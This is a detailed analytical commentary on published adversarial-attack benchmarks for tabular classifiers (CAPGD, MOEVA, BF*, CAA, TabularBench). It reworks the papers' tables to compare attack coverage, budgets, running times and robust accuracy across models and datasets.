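In the ablation study, Simonetto and colleagues calculated the coverage of every version of CAPGD by every other, pooling five seeds for each.

| Covering attack | Full CAPGD | No repair at each iteration | Random start only | Original start only | No adaptive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CAPGD | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| No repair at each iteration | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
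| Random start only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Original start only | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| No adaptive step | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The random start looks much more useful than the original start in this matrix. CAPGD's coverage of the full attack is 0.98 with only the random start and 0.87 with only the original start.

The robust accuracies suggest the opposite. Over the 20 settings, accuracy drops by a total of 631.0 points (an average of 31.6) with only the original start, and by 598.8 points (an average of 29.9) with only the random start.

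One possible explanation is that the averages give every setting the same weight, while the matrix counts rows. The two would be directly comparable if all settings had the same number of rows, but they can't all have 1,000. In that case, full CAPGD would break 6,885 rows in an average run, which is more than the 6,732 it broke in all five runs together. Converting the averages to rows with the inferred counts removes the difference in weighting:

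| Version of CAPGD | Rows broken in an average run | Rows broken over five runs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| full | 6,325 | 6,732 | 6% |
| original start only | 5,826 | 5,826 | 0% |
| no repair at each iteration | 5,729 | about 6,320 | 10% |
| random start only | 5,542 | about 6,660 | 20% |
| no adaptive step | 4,908 | about 5,640 | 15% |

In the matrix, full CAPGD's coverage of the random-start version is 0.99, so the union of the two contains about 6,732 / 0.99 = 6,800 rows. The random-start version accounts for 0.98 of these, or about 6,660. These estimates could be off by about 70 rows because the published coverages have only two decimals.

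The original-start version is deterministic, so its five runs should break the same 5,826 rows, and its coverage of full CAPGD should be 5,826 / 6,732 = 0.865. The matrix has 0.87, which supports both the inferred row counts and the assumption that the researchers pooled all the settings.

Unequal row counts therefore don't explain the reversal. The original start succeeds on 284 more rows than the random start in an average run, but on over 800 fewer when the successes from five runs are combined. The version without repair also changes places with both of them, so the order of the three middle versions in the table is reversed.

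The value of each starting point also depends on the number of runs counted. In a single run, CAPGD succeeds on 783 fewer rows without the original start and 499 fewer without the random start. Over five runs, it succeeds on 906 fewer rows without the random start but only about 70 fewer without the original start, because five random starts succeed on nearly all the rows that the original start does.

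TabNet on the loan data is an extreme case. In an average run, CAPGD breaks 343 loans from a random point and 566 from the original row. But according to the matrix, five random starts together miss at most about 100 of the original start's successes across all settings. Together they must therefore break at least about 460 of TabNet's loans, many more than any single random start does.

The published intervals for the random-start version never exceed ±1.4 points, but pooling its runs adds about 1,120 successes. That is 8.6% of all rows in URL, LCLD and WIDS, counting each row once per model.

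Arranging the same results by starting point makes for a fairer comparison, because it shows how many searches each total required:

| Starting points | Rows broken |
|---|---|
| one random point | 5,542 |
| the original row | 5,826 |
| the original row and one random point | 6,325 |
| five random points | about 6,660 |
| the original row and five random points | 6,732 |

If you run only one search, the original row is a better starting point than a random one. Adding a second search from a random point breaks 499 more rows. The next four random starts add 407 in total, or about 100 each.

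### Fairer ways to combine runs

For attacks to have equal budgets, the passes used for restarts must be counted. The TabularBench version of CAPGD has a setting for the number of restarts, 1 by default, and separate switches for the original and random starts, so researchers can match its budget to that of another attack. Repeating identical runs of a deterministic attack would waste its extra passes, which could instead go to more iterations, several step sizes or slightly different starting points.

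It is also more informative to record how often an attack breaks each row than to record only whether it ever does. Suppose an attack breaks a row in s out of k runs. If someone picks j of those runs at random, the probability that at least one of them breaks the row is

1 − C(k − s, j) / C(k, j)

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs from k. A row with two successes in five runs has a probability of 1 − 3/10 = 0.7 of appearing in the union of two runs. Averaging this over all rows gives the expected success rate for any number of runs up to k, so two attacks can be compared at every budget instead of only at one run or five.

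Overlap also needs a baseline, because two runs of the same attack with different seeds won't break exactly the same rows. In the invented example above, the random attack breaks about 420 rows in each run and 516 in two runs together, so each run has a coverage of only 420 / 516 = 0.81 of the rows broken by either run. A coverage of 0.81 between two different attacks would therefore be no evidence that they specialise in different rows.

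CAPGD's row of the matrix has 0.99 entries because the reduced versions with a random start broke a few rows that full CAPGD missed. Five new seeds of full CAPGD would probably have broken some new rows too, since each of its later random starts was still adding about 100. Comparing full CAPGD with a second set of its own runs would show whether removing a component ever helps or whether the extra rows came from luckier starting points.

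The bootstrap can provide an interval for any of these measures. A researcher draws n rows at random from the original n, allowing repeats, recalculates the measure, and does this several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Each drawn row must keep its outcomes for every attack, seed and architecture, because these outcomes aren't independent.

### Retraining the models

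None of these methods shows what would happen if someone trained the networks again. If T is the standard deviation between retrained models, R the standard error from the choice of rows, and A the standard deviation between attack runs, then the standard error of an average over m models with k attack seeds each is roughly

√(T² / m + R² + A² / (m · k))

With one model, m is 1, and running more attack seeds cannot reduce T. Suppose T is 3 points (an invented value), R is 1.0 and A is 0.1. The values of R and A are those for CAPGD against TabTransformer on URL.

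| Trained models | Attack seeds per model | Total attack runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 1.7 |

Running the attack once on each of five models is much more informative than running it five times on one model, and the 20 further runs in the last row add almost no information. It requires training four more models. Drawing a new data split for each model would also reduce the error from the choice of data rows, but we could not then tell how much of the variation came from the split and how much from the training seed.

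Some results in *TabularBench* suggest that T could be large for TabNet. Simonetto and colleagues trained it adversarially on the loan data seven times, once without data augmentation and once with each of six techniques. The seven models rank loans about equally well, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.64 and 0.70. But five of them catch practically none of the unpaid loans, one catches 13.7%, and one catches all of them by labelling every loan as bad. The models differ in their training data as well as their random choices, so these results don't isolate the effect of the seed. Still, models with similar ranking ability can differ widely in clean accuracy on the critical class, and robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy.

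Retraining is unlikely to overturn CAPGD's larger leads over CPGD as configured in 2024, but it could easily change the order of closely matched attacks. For example, the two single-start versions of CAPGD leave RLN with robust accuracies of 14.8% and 14.9% on URL. To compare attacks across retrained models, researchers should calculate the difference on each copy, because a copy that is unusually hard to attack affects both attacks' results. As with datasets, the sign test needs at least six copies, all favouring the same attack, to show a significant difference. The result would apply only to that architecture on that dataset.

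## What search attacks add, and how attacks are combined

CAPGD broke no rows on CTU in any run, so more seeds are unlikely to help, but a search attack might still break some. Simonetto and colleagues compared CAPGD with two search attacks, MOEVA and BF*, and then combined CAPGD with MOEVA in an attack they call CAA.

### How MOEVA and BF* search

MOEVA is a genetic algorithm that starts from copies of the original row and repeatedly produces new candidates by mixing the features of existing ones and changing some at random. In the 2024 comparison, it creates 100 candidates per round, keeps 200 for the next round, and stops after 100 rounds, so it tries about 10,000 candidates for each original row. CAPGD makes about 42 passes through the model.

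MOEVA tries to lower three scores for each candidate: the model's probability for the correct class, the distance from the original row, and the total penalty for broken constraints. Because it keeps these scores separate, a constraint measured in large units can't outweigh the model's response, as it can in CPGD and CAPGD.

Kulynych, Kireev and colleagues developed BF*, which treats the possible rows as points in a graph, linked by changes to their features, and explores the most promising points first. Simonetto and colleagues divided each numerical feature into 150 bins to make the graph finite. BF* handles categories and whole numbers but ignores relations between features, so the rows it produces satisfy them only by chance. It gives the same result with every seed.

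### Overlap with CAPGD

Simonetto and colleagues drew a Venn diagram of the rows that CAPGD, MOEVA and BF* break, added up over all 20 settings.

| Attacks that break the row | Rows |
|---|---|
| CAPGD and MOEVA | 5,299 |
| all three | 953 |
| MOEVA only | 953 |
| CAPGD only | 477 |
| MOEVA and BF* | 357 |
| BF* only | 5 |
| CAPGD and BF* | 3 |

The number 953 appears twice, probably by coincidence rather than through a copying error. The four regions for CAPGD add up to 6,732, the same total as in the diagram of gradient attacks, and the four for BF* add up to 1,318, the total inferred earlier. Both totals are correct only if the region for all three attacks contains 953. The paper's text separately gives 953 as the number that only MOEVA breaks.

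MOEVA and CAPGD together break 8,042 rows. MOEVA breaks 7,562 of these (94%) and CAPGD breaks 6,732 (84%). MOEVA breaks 1,310 rows that CAPGD misses, and CAPGD breaks 480 that MOEVA misses.

About half of MOEVA's 1,310 extra rows come from CTU, where it breaks roughly 630 in an average run and CAPGD breaks none. On the other three datasets, CAPGD is slightly stronger, with about 6,330 successes in an average run to MOEVA's 6,100. CAPGD has the lower robust accuracy in ten settings, including all five on WIDS, and MOEVA in eight, with two ties on CTU. Simonetto and colleagues describe gradient attacks on tables as faster but less successful than search attacks. CAPGD has fewer total successes than MOEVA only when CTU is included.

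BF* adds very little. It breaks 362 rows that CAPGD misses, but about 338 of them are botnet rows in one setting, TabNet on CTU, where MOEVA breaks every row. In the other 19 settings combined, BF* breaks about 980 rows, and CAPGD misses only about 24 of these.

### CAA

CAA runs CAPGD on every row that the model classifies correctly, and then MOEVA on those that CAPGD failed to break.

If A and B are the success sets of the two attacks, the result is

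robust accuracy = (c − |A ∪ B|) / n

where n and c have the same meaning as for a single attack. The order of the attacks doesn't affect this figure, apart from randomness, but it does affect the cost. Running the cheap attack first saves the expensive one from processing easy rows:

time ≈ CAPGD's time + share of rows that survive CAPGD × MOEVA's time

For TabTransformer on URL, CAPGD fails on 11.6% of the attacked rows. CAPGD takes 1 second and MOEVA takes 75 on the full set, so running MOEVA only on the rows where CAPGD fails should bring the total to about 10 seconds. CAA, which combines the attacks this way, took 17 seconds, presumably because part of MOEVA's running time doesn't shrink with the number of rows.

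The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, followed by running time in seconds.

| Setting | CAPGD | BF* | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 10.9 (1 s) | 93.2 (33 s) | 18.2 (75 s) | 8.9 (17 s) |
| URL, STG | 72.6 (2 s) | 93.2 (58 s) | 58.2 (90 s) | 58.0 (73 s) |
| URL, TabNet | 19.3 (8 s) | 90.9 (444 s) | 17.5 (165 s) | 11.0 (58 s) |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 27.1 (5 s) | 61.1 (154 s) | 10.7 (124 s) | 7.9 (83 s) |
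| LCLD, RLN | 0.2 (1 s) | 38.9 (147 s) | 0.8 (50 s) | 0.0 (10 s) |
| LCLD, VIME | 2.6 (1 s) | 52.6 (149 s) | 24.1 (49 s) | 2.4 (13 s) |
| LCLD, STG | 55.5 (3 s) | 53.0 (191 s) | 55.4 (60 s) | 53.6 (57 s) |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1 (4 s) | 95.1 (924 s) | 40.8 (107 s) | 40.8 (116 s) |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1 (7 s) | 13.0 (816 s) | 0.0 (157 s) | 0.0 (182 s) |
| WIDS, TabNet | 10.2 (5 s) | 73.1 (10,472 s) | 13.9 (77 s) | 5.3 (25 s) |

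Across all 20 settings, CAPGD took a little over a minute, CAA 21 minutes, MOEVA 28 minutes and BF* almost six hours. CAA is slower than MOEVA only on CTU, where the CAPGD stage removes no rows. The paper reports this overhead as below 14%, but for TabNet CAA took 182 seconds and MOEVA 157, a difference of 16%.

### Wins that follow from the design

According to the abstract of the CAA paper, CAA outperforms all existing attacks in 17 of the 20 settings. Compared with the best of CAPGD, MOEVA and BF*, CAA wins in 14 settings, ties in five and loses in one. All five ties are on CTU. No attack had any effect in two of them, and CAA equals MOEVA in the other three. Counting those three as wins gives 17.

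Even the 14 wins are weaker evidence than they seem. CAA combines CAPGD and MOEVA and breaks every row that either of them breaks, so apart from randomness it can't do worse than either. It beats both whenever each breaks at least one row that the other misses. Only BF*, which isn't part of CAA, could have done better. Three of the wins are by only 0.2 points, and one of those, for STG on URL, is well within the published intervals of 0.8 and 0.9 points.

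CAA does worse than another attack only once, for STG on LCLD, where BF* beats it by 0.6 points, or about six of the 1,000 loans. The paper says these are the rows that only BF* can break, but the diagram shows only five such rows across all settings. So in some runs, CAA must also miss at least one loan that CAPGD or MOEVA breaks in other runs. BF* took more than three times as long as CAA in this setting.

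Running CAPGD and MOEVA once each, as CAA does, breaks slightly more rows than running MOEVA five times, with a fraction of the computation. CAA's robust accuracies correspond to about 7,630 broken rows in an average run, compared with 7,562 for five runs of MOEVA together and 6,732 for five runs of CAPGD. This comparison is better evidence that the two attacks complement each other than the number of settings CAA wins.

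### The worst case for each row

Scoring a model by the union of several attacks' successes is standard for images. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of Auto-PGD with different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, and a black-box random search. An image counts as robust only if all four fail on it. The attacks work in different ways so that the random search, which doesn't use gradients, can still succeed where misleading gradients make Auto-PGD fail. CAA applies the same idea to tabular data, combining one gradient attack with one search attack.

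This row-by-row worst case is stricter than the lowest robust accuracy from any single attack. For TabNet on URL, the best single attack, MOEVA, leaves a robust accuracy of 17.5%, but CAA leaves only 11.0%. AURORA, the tool by Silva and colleagues, bases its worst-case score on the lowest robust accuracy from any single attack instead of combining the attacks row by row.

If every counted success is genuine, adding another weak attack can lower the measured robust accuracy but can't raise it, so the stricter rule is safe for judging a model. It is less suitable for judging the attacks themselves, because the final figure doesn't show which attacks produced the successes.

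### Surviving gradient attacks is not robustness

Simonetto and colleagues also ran CAA with 50 to 1,000 rounds of MOEVA. The table shows robust accuracy, in per cent, for these runs and for CAPGD alone.

| Setting | CAPGD alone | CAA, 50 rounds | CAA, 100 | CAA, 200 | CAA, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU, RLN | 97.8 | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| CTU, VIME | 95.1 | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
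| CTU, TabNet | 96.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CTU, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| CTU, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| URL, VIME | 56.3 | 53.8 | 49.5 | 34.7 | 28.5 |
| URL, TabNet | 19.3 | 14.0 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 27.1 | 10.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 10.5 |
| LCLD, STG | 55.5 | 53.7 | 53.6 | 53.5 | 53.6 |

A long enough search succeeds on practically every row against three of the five CTU models, although all five look robust under gradient attacks alone. Even after the standard 100 rounds of search, RLN looks about as robust as TabTransformer, which 1,000 rounds barely affect. More gradient steps would not have exposed RLN's weakness, because CAA's result for RLN is the same with 5 iterations of CAPGD as with 100.

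The different groups of relations in CTU help to explain the gap. With only the equality for packets sent enforced, VIME's robust accuracy is 95.1% under CAPGD but 2.8% under CAA, probably because MOEVA can keep the sums equal by leaving the packet counts alone and changing other features. The 324 inequalities are a bigger obstacle for MOEVA. Removing them lowers VIME's robust accuracy under CAA from 40.8% to 2.4%, while removing the equality for packets sent lowers it only to 21.0%.

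STG's robust accuracy stays at 95.3% under CAA with every subset of relations tested. This makes it more plausible that the model is robust, since two very different attacks fail even when fewer relations constrain them. It doesn't prove robustness, because both attacks might miss adversarial examples for the same rows.

In the paper's table, robust accuracy falls by more than one point between 100 and 1,000 rounds in 12 of the 20 settings, including all ten on URL and WIDS. The standard 100 rounds therefore overstate robustness for most of these models. The paper states that more rounds reduce robust accuracy in only four settings, but these are the ones with the largest falls, of 14 points or more.

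### When a longer search does worse

For TabTransformer on LCLD, robust accuracy rises from 7.9% after 100 rounds to 10.5% after 1,000. The cause is the way MOEVA chooses which candidates to keep. Suppose it has room for only two of these three invented candidates:

| Candidate | Probability of correct class | Distance | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0 | success |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.02 | misclassified but invalid |
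| R | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | valid but classified correctly |

Q scores better than P on probability and distance, P scores better than Q on the penalty, and R has the smallest distance. No candidate is at least as good as another on all three scores, so all three lie on the Pareto front, and the scores don't clearly favor P. If MOEVA drops P to keep the population varied, it loses a success it had already found.

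Simonetto and colleagues tested this explanation by making the population ten times larger. With the normal population, MOEVA's success rate peaked at around 100 rounds and then declined. With the larger one, it rose more slowly but kept rising, and the run took 3.4 times as long.

The same remedy as for CAPGD would take less compute. It would save any candidate that passes the full success test, even if MOEVA later drops it from the population. The number of successes could then never fall during a run.

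Longer searches don't replace BF* either. For STG on LCLD, CAA leaves 53.6% after 1,000 rounds, and BF* still does better with 53.0%.

### CAA as a benchmark

*TabularBench* uses CAA as the standard attack for ranking more than 200 models and defences, with 10 iterations of CAPGD and 100 rounds of MOEVA. The fixed budget makes the results comparable, but the CTU sweep shows that they can be very misleading. Adversarial training appears to raise VIME's robust accuracy on CTU from 40.8% to 94.0%. The ordinary RLN model also had 94.0% robust accuracy after 100 rounds, but fell to 0% by 1,000 rounds. Adversarial training may have made VIME more robust, or it may only have slowed the search.

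The same doubt applies to *TabularBench*'s fifth dataset, which uses 24,222 features to describe malicious and harmless programs. CAA lowers the accuracy of the five standard models by at most two points, and *TabularBench* calls them completely robust. All the accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests that the attack targeted only about 100 programs. The attack had only 100 rounds to search so many features, so its failure is weak evidence of robustness.

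The benchmark lists STG's robust accuracy on WIDS as 50.3%, which is probably a misprint. VIME's figure in the neighbouring column is also 50.3%, whereas the original CAA paper reports 63.8% for STG and a later rerun of CAA against STG produced 63.6%.

That rerun comes from *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, by Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025). They attacked two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on URL, LCLD and WIDS, but not on CTU, which has too many features for them. Both models are transformers pretrained on synthetic tables, and they classify a new row by comparing it with labelled examples supplied at prediction time. The researchers also attacked *TabularBench*'s models again, with an epsilon of 0.5, the standard budgets and five attack seeds.

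| Model | Dataset | Clean | CAPGD | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | LCLD | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 |
| TabPFNv2 | URL | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabPFNv2 | WIDS | 70.7 | 49.2 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | LCLD | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 |
| TabICL | URL | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |
| TabICL | WIDS | 75.5 | 38.2 | 30.5 |

A gradient attack alone is a poor basis for ranking models, as TabICL's results on URL show. Under CAPGD, TabICL has the highest robust accuracy of the seven neural models, at 82.9% compared with 71.5% for STG. Under CAA, it drops to 20.2%, far below STG's 56.9%. Even the 20.2% is an upper bound, since robust accuracy on URL more than halved for both foundation models when MOEVA's rounds rose from 50 to 200.

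Djilani and colleagues varied epsilon only for CAA, reasoning that its results would also represent CAPGD because CAA includes CAPGD as a step. But the two attacks' results differ by 63 points for TabICL on URL, so they need not change with epsilon in the same way.

The rerun also checks the 2024 results. In 14 of the 15 settings that the two papers share, CAPGD's robust accuracy differs by at most 2.3 points. The exception is TabTransformer on LCLD, where it is 36.9% in the rerun instead of 27.1%. The papers probably used different loans, since clean accuracy there also differs slightly, but a fresh sample of 1,000 would rarely shift the result by almost ten points. CAA's figures for the same setting, 5.6% and 7.9%, are 2.3 points apart. MOEVA succeeds on many of the loans where CAPGD fails, so the combined result depends less on how well CAPGD works.

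### Trees and borrowed examples

MOEVA needs only a model's output probabilities, so CAA can also attack ensembles of decision trees by skipping the CAPGD stage. The original CAA paper reports that on LCLD this lowers XGBoost's accuracy from 68.3% to 9.1% and a random forest's from 64.3% to 22.3%.

Adversarial examples made for other models can fool a model more often than a direct attack does. Simonetto and colleagues ran CAA on their five neural networks and tested the resulting rows on the random forest. The most effective set reduced the forest's robust accuracy to 5.3% on LCLD, so the direct attack had missed adversarial versions of at least 17% of the loans. These extra successes are genuine, because CAA returns either a valid adversarial row within epsilon or the unchanged original. Djilani and colleagues found the same pattern. Their random forest's accuracy on LCLD was 27.5% under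 the direct attack and 6.5% against rows made for VIME. TabICL's accuracy on URL was 20.2% under the direct attack and 17.5% against rows made for RLN.

Researchers who already have results for several models can therefore test each model on the rows made for the others and add any successes to the union. This takes one pass through the model per row and lets gradient attacks contribute to the evaluation of tree ensembles.

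### Later attacks

No one has yet tested newer attacks directly against CAA in these settings. Ben-Tov and colleagues report that CaFA has higher rates of valid success than earlier attacks on three datasets and two architectures. Djilani and colleagues considered CaFA for their study but rejected it because its constraint-mining tool can't handle the number of constraints their datasets produce. Comparing CaFA with CAA on those datasets would require a different source of constraints, such as the handwritten rules.

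Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary on the Table*, present a black-box attack that uses only the predicted class. It ranks features by their influence on the prediction and changes the most influential ones. Its success rates are above 95% for every model and dataset tested, and mostly 100%. Kazoom and colleagues cite CAA but don't run it, and their five datasets include Titanic passengers, tic-tac-toe positions and a balance scale. In the last two, the features fully determine the correct answer. Moving a weight on the scale can make it tip the other way, so a model that changes its prediction may be right. Such a success isn't comparable with one of CAA's, so a 100% success rate on these datasets is no reason to rank the new attack above CAA.

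*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* uses a CAPGD-inspired attack on two other datasets. To attack tree ensembles, it trains a small neural network to imitate the target's probabilities, attacks that network for 50 steps, and tests the altered rows on the real model. The same approach would let CAA use CAPGD against XGBoost, as long as it kept the repair and the full success test.
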